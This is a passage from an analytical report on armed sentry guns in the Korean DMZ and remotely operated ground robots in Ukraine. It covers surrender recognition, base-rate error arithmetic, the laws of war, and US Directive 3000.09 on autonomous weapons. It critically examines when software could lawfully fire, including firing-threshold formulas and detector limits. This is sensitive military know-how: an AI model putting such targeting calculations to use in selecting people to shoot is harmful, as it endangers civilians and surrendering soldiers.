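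Detecting a person at three kilometres is much easier than judging what the person is doing. Suppose an operator zooms in until the camera's view is one degree wide, and the image is 1,920 pixels across. At three kilometres, the view is 52 metres wide, so a standing person is about 66 pixels tall and a raised arm is about four pixels thick. That may be enough to detect a person, but probably not to tell raised hands from a raised rifle.

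A long range also extends beyond the area where a person's presence is suspicious. The demarcation line is about two kilometres from the zone's southern edge, so someone three kilometres north of that edge is on the North Korean side and has not intruded on the South.

### The closed-zone argument

Neither gun can tell an attacker from a harmless person. Velez-Green, then at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, accepted this limit but argued that it did not matter in the DMZ. He wrote that the zone is so heavily fortified that no civilians live or travel there, and that most North Korean refugees go round it through China, Laos and Thailand. He concluded that anyone who gets within range can reasonably be presumed a combatant. According to Velez-Green, Samsung's engineers therefore programmed the SGR-A1 to treat any human in the zone as an enemy. He thought the same gun would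 do more harm than good on the US-Mexican border, where very few of the people crossing are a military threat.

On this argument, the software only has to tell a human from a deer, because closing the border zone with a fence, mines and a ban on entry is supposed to establish who anyone inside it is. Closing the farm track, by contrast, only made up for a detector that missed people.

The argument works only if nearly everyone who enters the zone is an attacker, and this does not follow from the fact that most refugees take another route. Suppose 1,000 people flee the North in a year, five of them through the zone, and one armed raider also crosses it. Five of the six people the gun detects are then refugees, even though 99.5 per cent of refugees went another way. StrategyPage (2020) reports that most incidents involving people in the zone are escape attempts by North Koreans. It gives no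 figures and is not a strong source, but its account contradicts the presumption.

### Who enters the zone

Defectors are the hardest people to tell from raiders, because they have good reasons to behave the same way. They move at night and hide from North Korean guards, and they may be soldiers in uniform. People also cross northward. StrategyPage (2010) describes a South Korean criminal who crossed the zone to escape arrest.

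Residents of Daeseong-dong, a South Korean village inside the demilitarized zone near Panmunjom, farm the surrounding fields under military protection. An army could keep automatic guns away from the village, but the zone would still be only partly closed to civilians, so the army would need separate evidence for each gun about who may be in front of it.

South Korean soldiers work in the zone too. A North Korean mine injured three of them near the demarcation line on 21 September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson* (2026). After an explosion, a soldier may be lying down, separated from his patrol and unable to give a password, so the presumption is most dangerous to him when he needs help.

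Even North Korean soldiers in the zone are not always attacking. A working party can stray over the line by mistake. Yun (2026) writes in *South Korea plans major cut to frontline troops* that reported crossings have increased as the North strengthens its positions. According to Asia Business Daily's *파괴된 GP복원 서두른다*, South Korean troops respond to crossings with warning broadcasts and warning shots. In practice, the army therefore does not treat a person's presence, even in enemy uniform, as sufficient reason to shoot to kill.

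The law of war protects soldiers who surrender, and Velez-Green reports that the SGR-A1 can recognise surrender when a person drops a weapon and raises both hands. A photograph published by Human Rights Watch (2012) shows the robot in a test with a man playing a surrendering soldier. One staged surrender is not enough to estimate an error rate, and it does not cover a person who has no weapon to drop, cannot lift an injured arm, or is standing in tall grass.

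The demilitarized zone has become a large nature reserve, and according to StrategyPage (2020), the "intruder" is usually an animal. Suppose 5,000 animals and five people pass a gun in a year, and the software detects all five people but also mistakes 1 per cent of the animals for humans. It then makes 55 reports, of which 50 are animals. If one of the five people is an attacker, only 1 of the 55 reports would justify shooting. Keeping people out of the zone makes it more plausible that a person found there is hostile, but it also increases the share of reports that are false alarms caused by animals.

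### Whether the SGR-A1 could fire by itself

Samsung has consistently denied that the robot could fire automatically. In 2007, the company told *Popular Science* that a person had to turn a key before pressing the fire button. Its spokesman Huh Kwang-hak said in 2010 that the robots "cannot automatically fire", and in 2013 TribLive reported that, according to the company, a human in a remote bunker must decide whether to fire. The brochure likewise describes the weapon as optional and remotely operated. Human Rights Watch called the robot a precursor to autonomous weapons and said it fires "if a human grants the command". The group campaigns against such weapons and had little reason to play down the robot's abilities.

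Velez-Green collected evidence that the sentry gun has an autonomous function. A report by California Polytechnic State University for the US Office of Naval Research describes one, as do the roboticist Ronald Arkin, the *International Review of the Red Cross* and several news organisations. Velez-Green also cites Myung Ho Yoo, who led Samsung's development team and said in 2007 that the decision to shoot "should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green infers from this that the robot must be able to make that decision.

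That inference is weak, since an engineer could say the same about a robot that cannot fire alone. The reports may also repeat one another, so their number may add little support. But Samsung had a reason to deny an automatic mode after bad publicity about killer robots, and a prototype may have had a function that the company later disabled. Velez-Green concludes that the conflicting reports leave the question open. An independent inspection of the firing circuit could settle it for a particular unit. The software cannot fire the gun if a physical switch cuts the circuit until an operator closes it. If the only barrier is a software setting, somebody can change it, as experts suggested to TribLive.

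Velez-Green argues for automatic fire because it is faster. Several groups could cross at once and overwhelm the operators, and a sniper could escape before an operator gave permission to fire. He argues that a faster defence would also deter attacks. But the claimed ranges give operators plenty of time to respond to a person on foot. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second would take almost half an hour to get from the SGR-A1's daytime detection range to the range of its machine gun, and more than nine minutes from its night-time detection range. Operators would not have that time if the robot first detected an intruder in bushes 100 metres away, but it would also be harder to be sure who was there.

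Velez-Green concedes that an operator on the loop might switch the gun off too late to save the first people it wrongly shot.

### Operators who keep the trigger

The Super aEgis II is less disputed. New Atlas describes a fully autonomous mode and a manual one. DoDAAM engineers told the BBC in 2015 that the original version could fire automatically, and that customers had asked for safeguards because they feared it might make a mistake. Only the company has said what its customers wanted, but its account fits reports of how armies use the gun. StrategyPage (2020) adds that DoDAAM can modify most of the safety features at a customer's request to allow automatic fire. It reports no confirmed case of the gun hitting somebody in that mode. Each buyer therefore decides whether a human must authorize the gun to fire.

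Israel's Sentry-Tech system, made by Rafael, has machine guns on towers along the Gaza fence. Observers activate the guns from a command centre, according to Aviation Week's *Israel Defends Gaza Border With Remote-Control Guns*. Ynetnews' *Automated border* describes operators who watch by camera and fire once they have identified a target.

This arrangement depends on the link between the operator and the gun. According to the Middle East Institute, Hamas used drones in the October 2023 attack to sabotage the communications and surveillance systems and destroy guns, leaving the soldiers monitoring the border unable to see it. An automatic gun might have kept firing without the link, but nobody could have stopped it from shooting the wrong person.

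An operator does not guarantee correct identification either. *Israel Installs Cranes Equipped With Unmanned Machine Guns to Kill Gazans* (Carroll, 2026) relays reports from human rights groups and local journalists that Israel had mounted remotely operated guns on 23 cranes in Gaza and shot civilians with them. Unicef said one of these guns hit a 12-year-old girl in her tent. If the reports are right, the operators either misjudged whom they were shooting at or fired under orders that allowed it, and a better person detector would not prevent either problem.

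### Deployment and known failures

Little public information is available about the Korean guns. In 2010, Agence France-Presse reported one SGR unit on trial at a guard post, at a cost of 400 million won (about $330,000). According to SecurityInformed, Samsung later said that it had successfully deployed the robots along the DMZ. The army did not disclose how many robots there were or where they were, according to Computerworld's *South Korea deploys robots armed with machine guns at DMZ border*. StrategyPage (2020) reports that the South Korean army bought most of the Super aEgis II guns for the border.

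Reports of missed people are older and less well supported. The Register (2007) reported Samsung's claim that its software ignored false alarms. StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2008) reported that South Korea had halted plans for armed robots after a year-long test because the sensors had failed to detect refugees or North Korean troops. That report named no official source, and the halt had ended by the time of the 2010 trial.

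The best-documented failure was mechanical, not a failure of detection. At 7.41 a.m. on 3 May 2020, North Korean soldiers fired four rounds at a South Korean post. Twenty minutes later, the South Korean commander tried to return fire with a remotely fired K-6 heavy machine gun. The gun did not fire, despite three attempts to fix it, and the military found a broken firing pin, according to Asia Business Daily. Soldiers fired a different gun at 8.13. StrategyPage identified the failed weapon as a Super aEgis II and speculated that its sensors had found nobody to shoot at, but the military's explanation is more specific and more credible.

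An automatic trigger would not have eliminated the first 20 minutes of delay, and firing sooner might not have been better. The United Nations Command (2020), which oversees the armistice on the southern side, found that both armies had violated it but could not determine whether the North Korean shots were deliberate.

A person in the loop can also make mistakes. In January 2023, a South Korean soldier accidentally fired four rounds from a remotely operated KR-6 near the border, according to Stars and Stripes (2025).

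### Fewer soldiers and more alarms

South Korea has put more effort into surveillance. It tried electronic border sensors from 2006 to 2009 and had installed them along the whole front-line fence by 2016. The sensors raised an alarm when part of the image changed, so trees moving in the wind could set them off. 강's *야간·폭설에도 휴전선 침투 감지… AI 초소병, 연말 신고합니다* quotes a military official who said the false alarms exhausted soldiers so much that they had to change shifts every 20 minutes. Patrols also had to go out and check the alarms, so the sensors freed up fewer soldiers than the army had hoped.

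The newer software is supposed to tell people from animals. For one pilot project, the army planned to train it on more than two million items, including footage of animals and of soldiers' clothing and movements, according to KBS World's *Les forces armées sud-coréennes introduisent un système de surveillance d'IA*. This training addresses the right weakness, but the number of items does not measure how well the software performs.

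In October 2026, the army told parliament that it would finish an AI control system for border guarding by 2033. The defence ministry wants to cut the guard force from 22,000 to about 6,000 by 2040. Segye Ilbo's *육군 'GOP 경비여단' 창설 추진...군단별 DMZ경계작전 일원화* reports that the plan adds legged robots and drones for surveillance, along with weapons that include fixed, remote-controlled guns. One guard post due for completion in 2029 will have radar, lidar and remote-controlled guns, and soldiers will go there only for operations.

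The remote controls suggest that a soldier will still decide when to fire, but fewer soldiers will be checking the alarms. In the pilot project, each person at the front row of screens watched three kilometres of border. If every three-kilometre stretch produced one false alarm an hour, the whole border would produce about 2,000 a day. Operators facing that many alarms might start dismissing or approving them without looking properly.

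General Kim Kyu-ha, the army's chief of staff, wants to send mobile robots into the zone in place of soldiers, but warned that one might accidentally cross the demarcation line and cause an incident. The Korea Times reports that he and the American commander in Korea agreed that the robots needed thorough testing first.

### The missing measurements

The published accounts of both guns contain no test data from which an outsider could work out an error rate. A buyer, or a parliament deciding how far to rely on such guns, would need at least these:

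| Question | Data needed |
|---|---|
| How often does the gun miss intruders? | Staged approaches by people walking, crawling and lying still, by day and night in every season, with the distance at first detection |
| How often does it report an animal or a branch as a person? | A year of alarms from several sites, with the cause of each |
| Who enters the zone? | A record of every confirmed person, including defectors, civilians and South Korean soldiers |
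| Does it recognise surrender? | Trials with people who are unarmed, wounded or partly hidden, as well as people with both hands up |
| Do operators decide correctly? | Staged alarms in which the operator does not know who is approaching |
| Does the weapon obey? | Counts of failures to fire on command and of shots without one |

Simulation cannot replace these measurements. In *Analysis of Remote Controlled Weapon Station(RCWS) Operational Alternatives*, Cha (2024) used a South Korean army model of weapon effectiveness to compare four ways of using remote guns in a forward guard unit. Such a model can help an army decide where to put its guns, but it cannot measure how often a camera in the field misses someone crawling through grass.

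The surrender trials would take the most work, because showing that the software overlooks fewer than 1 surrender in 1,000 would require about 3,000 staged surrenders without a failure, by the rule of three. Recording who enters the zone would take much less work, because the control centres already receive the alarms and send patrols to investigate some of them. The record would also test the closed-zone argument directly by showing how many of the people found there had come to attack.

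## Armed ground robots in Ukraine and people who surrender

Ukraine's armed robots operate in areas where no fence or ban on entry separates enemy fighters from other people. The same tree line may hold Russian soldiers who are fighting, others who are wounded or want to surrender, and Ukrainian soldiers moving up behind the robot. Some civilians still live in nearby villages. Russian soldiers have surrendered to robots in Ukraine several times, and those cases give some idea of what a robot would have to recognise before it could decide for itself whether to fire.

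### What the robots do

In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village in the Kharkiv region, with dozens of ground robots and small attack drones. According to Ryan (2026), a retired Australian general, the robots carried out surveillance, cleared mines and fired machine guns, but they needed human operators.

The following summer, a single robot with a heavy machine gun held a crossroads for 45 days against repeated Russian attacks. According to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026), its remote operator depended on aerial drones to detect the attackers and send their positions.

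President Zelensky made a larger claim on 13 April 2026, saying that unmanned platforms alone, "ground systems and drones", had taken an enemy position for the first time in the war and that its occupiers had surrendered (President of Ukraine, *Every New Ukrainian Development Shortens the Distance to Peace*, 2026). He gave no place, date or number of prisoners. Experts quoted in The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026) called the statement mainly a PR move, and one thought the position was probably small and secondary.

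Others added to the claim when they repeated it. The Decoder reported that seven different robotic systems took part, but in the speech the seven names appear in a sentence about 22,000 missions along the whole front. 404 Media found it unclear which mission Zelensky meant. His description closely fits an operation in July 2025, for which a Ukrainian brigade had already claimed the same first. *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (YAC News, September 2026) reported that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, wanted to see a Russian position taken without infantry within a year. That would be an odd goal if the army had already done it in April, though he may have meant something bigger.

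By autumn 2026, armed robots were a regular part of large operations. In Operation Vivaldi, a counteroffensive around Lyman in eastern Ukraine, the Third Army Corps used remotely controlled vehicles carrying heavy machine guns, grenade launchers or explosives, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian military reports regaining 277 km² during Vivaldi*. Converted bomber drones carried some of the vehicles behind Russian lines. The corps says it took about 250 prisoners, but robots did not capture all of them. Censor.NET's *During Operation 'Vivaldi', 3rd Army Corps fighters cleared settlements* describes assault troops who got out of armoured vehicles, cleared cellars and dugouts, and took prisoners themselves.

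Robots have also attacked without infantry. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reports that Russian drones defeated one such attack. If any Russians had wanted to surrender, no soldiers would have been there to disarm and guard them.

### Who drives, who aims and who fires

Most of these robots are remotely operated, as Jacob Parakilas of the research institute RAND Europe explains in Homeland Security Newswire's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine*. Journalists often call them autonomous without saying which task the software performs. The operator needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam, or a fibre-optic cable, which a blast can cut, so Ukraine has a strong reason to automate more.

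Driving is the task that has been automated furthest. The robot maker Tencore says that its AI KIT software drove robots on a 17-hour combat route in late August 2026. According to Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026), the software assesses an obstacle by its size and nature and does not need to identify it. Tencore calls this the world's first such operation, but Katola (2026) points out in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* that the company had said only "maybe" a few weeks earlier. The mission is not evidence that the software could choose whom to shoot.

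Other software helps the operator find people. According to the Lowy Institute, DevDroid, which makes armed robots, has added a system that uses several cameras, including thermal ones, to detect people and movement at longer range. The operator then decides how to respond. The Decoder, citing the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the range of automatic target recognition in Ukraine at up to two kilometres, but without an error rate, this figure is of little use for judging how accurately the software recognises people.

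Tracking software can keep a robot's gun aimed at a moving soldier while the operator decides whether to fire. The soldier may then drop his rifle after the operator approves the shot but before the gun fires. The approval should therefore expire within a second or two, or sooner if his posture changes.

There is much less evidence that the robots fire without human approval. According to the CSIS report, humans still made all attack decisions in the spring of 2026. Fire without approval can't be ruled out, since Radio Svoboda published an article in October headlined "Found, struck. Now without an operator". But the remark quoted beneath the headline describes only software that helps with aiming, by spotting a target a kilometre away and marking it with a square. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, told the Associated Press that AI can automate part of the process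 of finding and striking a target. UNIAN reports him as saying that the aim is effectiveness, not 100 per cent autonomy.

Loosely worded accounts make these robots sound more independent than they are. In Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Droid TW 7.62 UGV Helps Repel Russian Assault*, DevDroid describes the robot itself as detecting and destroying two drones and opening fire on infantry, but a soldier, whose unit the article names, was operating it.

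### How soldiers have surrendered

The best-documented case took place in the Kharkiv region in the summer of 2025. According to the 3rd Assault Brigade's statement in *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender* (Hubina, 2025), Russian soldiers held a fortified tree line that had withstood two Ukrainian assaults. The brigade sent explosive drones and a ground robot carrying three anti-tank mines, which blew up at the entrance to a dugout.

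The dugout was still partly standing, so the operators received an order to hit it again. As a second robot approached, two survivors held up a piece of cardboard with "We want to surrender" written on it in Russian. The operators called off the strike and sent a small reconnaissance drone, which the men followed to a place the operators had chosen. There they lay face down until infantry came for them. Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* bases this account on interviews with the operators and on their footage.

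An aerial drone filmed the sign, so the evidence of surrender did not depend on the camera of the robot carrying the mines. The robot was heading for a dugout, not a particular person. If software had been driving it to a fixed point and was programmed to set off the mines on arrival, even a perfect person detector would have made no difference unless it was connected to the detonator.

Charter 97's *The AFU Robots Defeated The Russians By Capturing A Position With Prisoners* (2025), retelling a Washington Post report, describes the men as armed when they came out of the trees and followed the drone. Software that treated every armed Russian as a target would have shot them. The operators had good reason to hold fire in spite of the weapons, because they could read the sign and had watched the men obey.

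Accounts differ on how many people surrendered. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes what appears to be the same event, but with 17 prisoners and a robot that fired a rocket and broadcast a demand to surrender. Unless the newspaper was describing a separate action, the operators' own account and footage of two men are more credible because they are closer to the event.

A second case comes from a video that DevDroid published in January 2026, said to show the front near Pokrovsk. Three soldiers, one of them bleeding, leave a shelter with their hands raised, walk up to a robot with a machine gun, take off their equipment and lie down. Kohlmaier (2026), in *Ukrainian combat robot captures Russian soldiers*, warns that nobody could verify the video independently and that Ukrainian soldiers may have been nearby. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers*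 credited the capture to an "autonomous" robot working without infantry. But DevDroid's head of research, Oleg Fedorishin, said the surrender surprised him and he suspected that soldiers were close by and aerial drones were helping, according to Antena 3's *„Niciun risc pentru trupele noastre”*. He added that units do not share full details with manufacturers.

In Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (2026), a Ukrainian instructor describes how some Russians near Huliaipole heard a machine gun and surrendered, not knowing that they were facing a robot. The robot made noise and drew attention, while the Ukrainian soldiers behind it covered the Russians with their own weapons and led them away.

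These accounts come from those who took the prisoners or sold the robots, and both groups have reason to publish successes. The accounts do not show how many soldiers died trying to surrender to a robot because the operator missed the sign. The Lowy Institute reports Fedorov's claim that more than 100 Russians surrendered over one winter because of unmanned systems. That figure also leaves out failed attempts to surrender, and it includes surrenders to aerial drones.

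### Whom the law protects

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, binds both Russia and Ukraine. Its basic rule, called distinction, requires an attacker to tell civilians from combatants and to aim only at combatants and military objects. A civilian loses this protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting.

If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. The Protocol does not quantify doubt, so it provides no explicit confidence threshold. When Britain ratified the treaty, it stated that it understood the rule to cover substantial doubt that remains after a proper assessment, and to leave intact a commander's duty to protect his troops.

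The Protocol also forbids attacks on anyone who is hors de combat, or out of the fight. This covers people who are in the enemy's power, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend themselves because of wounds, sickness or unconsciousness. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The rule on doubt concerns civilians, so it offers little protection to a uniformed soldier who might be surrendering. He depends instead on a test that protects anyone who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as out of the fight. Under that test, an army would have a weak excuse for missing a soldier's raised hands if it had chosen a camera too coarse to show them.

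Finally, attackers must take precautions. They must do everything feasible to check that a target is lawful, and must cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is protected. The operators in Kharkiv did this when they called off the second explosion. The duty lasts until the weapon can no longer be stopped, so a person or a machine has to keep watching the target until then.

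### Cues that a person detector does not supply

A person detector produces a box and a score. The three men near Pokrovsk would have produced much the same boxes with their hands up as they had when carrying rifles. The US Army's scale for making out human targets, described by Self and colleagues, includes a level for telling a rifle from a rake, but has no level for surrender. Software that recognised surrender would need to work from cues like these:

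| Cue | What the software would have to establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped weapon | The object is a weapon, and its owner has given it up | A man may surrender with a rifle on his back, or drop it to throw a grenade |
| Raised hands | Both arms are up and the hands are empty | People also raise their arms to climb out of a trench, and an injured man may be unable to |
| Sign or white cloth | The message means surrender | Rain, distance or the camera's angle can make it unreadable |
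| Wound | The injury leaves the person unable to fight | A lightly wounded soldier can still shoot, and a serious wound may not show |
| Stillness | The person is unconscious or has given up | A sniper also lies still |
| Obedience | The person is doing what a drone or loudspeaker told him to do | He may be going the same way by chance |

A wounded soldier can easily look like a threat. Interfax-Ukraine's *Third Army Corps releases testimonies of Russians captured during operation Vivaldi* reports that prisoners said on video that nobody evacuated the wounded, whose only chance was to crawl to a collection point. They were speaking in captivity, but their account is plausible. On a robot's camera, a wounded man crawling through the grass may look like a scout trying to get closer. Lawyers could also disagree about whether he was unable to defend himself or was trying to escape, and sharper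 images would not settle that question.

Most of the cues are changes over time. To detect that a man has dropped his rifle, the software must match him to the person who was holding it earlier. At Aberdeen, one robot gave a person a new number after they had walked behind a building. If software did that to a man who had surrendered, it would no longer link him to his surrender.

Ordering a prisoner to lie down may also make him harder to detect. In tests by Kramer and colleagues, even detectors trained on people lying down scored poorly at detecting them. Detecting a person is the easiest part of recognising a surrender. If an armed robot loses track of a prisoner on the ground, it may not aim at him, but it may hit him when it fires at someone next to him.

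A robot that can recognise a truck at two kilometres may be unable to tell whether a man has raised his hands. In the image from the camera assumed in the Korean example, a raised arm at that distance would be about six pixels thick.

### How base rates turn good accuracy into wrong targets

Suppose an army had software that combined all the cues to judge whether each person could lawfully be attacked. A robot with this software watches a town where 1,000 people pass by, 50 of whom are fighters it may lawfully attack. The software correctly judges 95 per cent of the fighters and 95 per cent of the other people.

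On average, the system flags 47.5 of the 50 fighters and 5 per cent of the 950 protected people, which is also 47.5. Half of the people it flags are therefore protected, even though its overall accuracy is 95 per cent.

| Judged correctly in each group | Fighters flagged | Protected people flagged | Flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 99% | 49.5 | 9.5 | 16% |
| 99.9% | 49.95 | 0.95 | 2% |

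In general, if b is the share of people who are lawful targets, s the share of those the software flags, and f the share of protected people it flags by mistake, the chance that a flagged person is a lawful target is

P = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

For 99 per cent of its flags to be correct while it still flags 47.5 fighters, the software could wrongly flag only about 0.48 of the 950 protected people, or roughly 1 in 2,000. By the rule of three, testers would need about 6,000 staged encounters with protected people, without one mistake, to show that the software met this standard. The calculation also assumes that the army knows how many fighters are in the town. If there are 5 instead of 50, about nine-tenths of the flags from the software with 95 per cent accuracy would be wrong.

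In a trench the proportions are reversed, which creates a less obvious danger. Suppose robots see 10,000 enemy soldiers, of whom 9,900 are fighting and 100 are surrendering. Suppose also that the software reports raised hands for 95 per cent of those surrendering and wrongly reports them for 5 per cent of those fighting. That gives 95 correct reports and 495 mistaken ones, so 84 per cent of the soldiers reported as having raised hands are still fighting.

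A robot that fired whenever this probability exceeded 80 per cent would shoot all 95 men whose gesture it had read correctly. Engineers could avoid this by making the robot hold fire at any sign of surrender until a person has looked, however rare surrender is. The robot would then also pause before shooting at 5 per cent of the soldiers who are fighting. That delay seems well worth accepting, particularly when no friendly soldiers are beside the robot.

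### How certain a machine would have to be

The formula that told the supply vehicle when to stop also gives a threshold for firing. Let C_wrong be the cost of shooting someone who is protected, and C_hold the cost of holding fire against someone who is not. Firing is better only when p, now the probability that the person is a lawful target, is higher than

p* = C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_hold)

If a wrongful killing is 1,000 times as bad as a missed chance to shoot, the threshold for firing is 0.999. It falls to 0.99 at a ratio of 100 and to about 0.91 at a ratio of 10. The gun must hold fire on a very small chance that the person is protected, whereas the vehicle had to brake on a very small chance that a person was there.

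The risk of holding fire depends on who is exposed. Fedorishin observed that a soldier who pretends to surrender may attack the troops who approach him or set off a grenade, but if he does this to a robot, it "destroys some metal and that's all". In 24ur.com's *Po zajetju ruskih vojakov*, a Ukrainian officer says that some frightened Russians blew themselves up and tried to take his soldiers with them. A robot lets the operator wait for clearer evidence with little risk to troops, so the threshold for firing should be higher than for a soldier standing in the same place. That threshold may have to be lower when an attacker who gets past the robot will reach a trench full of people, but protecting the robot itself is a poor reason to lower it.

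This arithmetic does not make it lawful to shoot one protected person for every 999 fighters. The duty to verify the target applies regardless of how the harms compare, and a commander who could learn more by waiting ten seconds may have to wait. Engineers also cannot use a neural network's score as p without checking it against real outcomes in similar places, and that check could be out of date within an afternoon if the share of fighters among the people there changes.

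### Arkin's case for machines, and the replies

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that machines could eventually be better than soldiers at distinguishing legitimate targets from protected people. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he points out that a robot has no life to protect, so it can let the other side shoot first. It does not feel fear, anger or a wish for revenge, and it can combine information from many sensors quickly. As evidence of soldiers' failings, he cites a US Army survey from the war in Iraq in which about 17 per cent of the soldiers and Marines agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents.

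Arkin designed an "ethical governor", a program that checks each proposed attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement and blocks any that break a rule. It can stop a weapon from firing near a hospital on its map. But it relies on other software to describe the scene. If the sensors detect an armed enemy but not the cardboard sign in his hand, the governor will evaluate the attack without accounting for his surrender.

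In *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012), Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, argues that robots can't sense well enough to separate civilians from combatants, especially when fighters wear no uniform. He adds that programmers have no usable definition of a civilian, because Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines civilians mainly as people who are not combatants. Even with better sensors, he argues, a machine would not understand a situation well enough to work out why people are behaving as they are, as a soldier can.

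Arkin accepts that the technology is not ready and has supported a moratorium until it is. He envisages robots for narrow missions, not as general replacements for infantry. His standard is whether the machine does better than people, who also shoot civilians and prisoners. Sharkey's first objection may weaken as sensors improve, and software has become far better at recognising objects since 2012. His objection about understanding remains stronger, because a man raising his arms to surrender differs from one raising them to climb out of a trench partly in what he intends.

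In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that a weapon that cannot recognise surrender need not be ruled out if its targets have very little time to surrender between launch and impact. A shell cannot recognise surrender either. But the longer a weapon spends among people while making its own decisions, the stronger the case for requiring it to recognise surrender. A ground robot that takes minutes to reach a dugout, or guards a crossroads for six weeks, gives people plenty of time to surrender.

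Some critics would reject the weapon even if it made fewer mistakes. Peter Asaro, also a philosopher, argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that a decision to kill requires human judgement, and that nobody may hand that duty to a machine. No accuracy test could answer this objection, but those who hold it have to consider the possibility that keeping a human in charge would lead to more innocent deaths.

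The surrenders in Ukraine support part of Arkin's argument. The operators were in no danger from the men in front of the robots, so they could wait, and in Kharkiv they did. But remote control gave them that advantage without letting software decide when to fire. The case for letting software decide depends on what happens when jamming cuts the link, or when operators are too tired or angry to judge well. A robot that holds fire after losing its link protects people who are surrendering, but it risks letting an attacker through.

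An army could test Arkin's claim fairly by filming actors in matching pairs of scenes, such as a man raising his arms to surrender and the same man raising them to throw a grenade. It would film at several distances and have some actors play wounded soldiers. Rested operators, tired operators and the software would each judge every scene, and the testers would count wrongful shots and missed attackers separately. They should also test operators who see the software's warnings but decide for themselves whether to fire. If that group did best, accuracy would not be a reason to let the software fire by itself.

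## Rules on when a weapon may act

Governments decide whether a robot may fire without an operator's approval. The best-known national policy is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Paul Scharre, who later published the story of the Marines and the cardboard box, led the group that drafted the original 2012 version, according to his commentary on the new one, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023).

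### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself once switched on, a definition that the Harvard Human Rights Clinic quotes in its criticism of the policy. A weapon with a human on the loop is still autonomous under this definition, because the operator can stop it but does not choose its targets.

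Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may still find people, track them, rank them, point them out to the operator and time the shot. Most of Ukraine's armed robots would therefore count as semi-autonomous, as would the robots DARPA tested at Fort Knox.

The boundary is harder to draw for groups. Suppose an operator sees five enemy soldiers in a tree line, marks the whole tree line and approves an attack. If a sixth person then walks in, it is unclear whether the approval covers him or the software has selected a target by itself. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) complains that nobody agrees on what "autonomous weapons" means and calls for the Pentagon to update its definitions.

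The Department of Defense requires that the people in charge of both kinds of weapon be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. A person does not have to approve each shot. A commander could exercise judgment earlier, by choosing the place, hours and type of target before switching the weapon on. An automatic sentry gun in a closed border zone would work like this. The army would then depend much more on the detector, because nobody would check its individual detections.

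The directive covers only weapons. The 2012 edition excluded unarmed, unmanned platforms, according to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, and the 2023 edition keeps that exclusion. The Army instead uses its hazard standard and safety releases to control the danger of a driverless supply vehicle running over and killing a soldier.

### Which weapons need senior review

A Pentagon directive normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and again before troops receive it. Some weapons are exempt, depending partly on whether the target is a person.

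| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Robot with a machine gun whose operator selects each target | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Gun that shoots down rockets aimed at a staffed base, while an operator supervises | No | It defends a base against objects |
| The same gun, set to fire at people who approach | Yes | It selects people as targets |
| Robot that searches a tree line and fires at people by itself | Yes | It selects people, and it is not defending a base or vehicle |
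| Unarmed supply vehicle | No | The directive does not apply |

The defensive exemptions cover only "materiel", which means equipment such as missiles, drones and vehicles. Autonomous weapons that target people do not qualify, although the directive does not ban them. This limit is sensible because a rocket flying towards a base has few innocent explanations, whereas a person walking towards it may be lost, deaf or trying to surrender.

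The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is harder to defend because it assumes that the operator selects the target. If the operator approves nearly everything the software marks, the weapon behaves much like an autonomous one but has not gone through the review.

Outsiders cannot tell how strict the review is. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report, which found that no weapon was known to have gone through the review. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had done so since, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need.

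The 2023 edition made the process clearer but not much stricter. According to Breaking Defense, it grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide programmes, but experts found no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

Larger changes may be coming. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as human in the loop, and the Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Formosa Deportiva's version of the report, *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, adds that a presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on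 autonomy in weapons. That deadline passed in September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive since.

### Why the directive sets no detection rate

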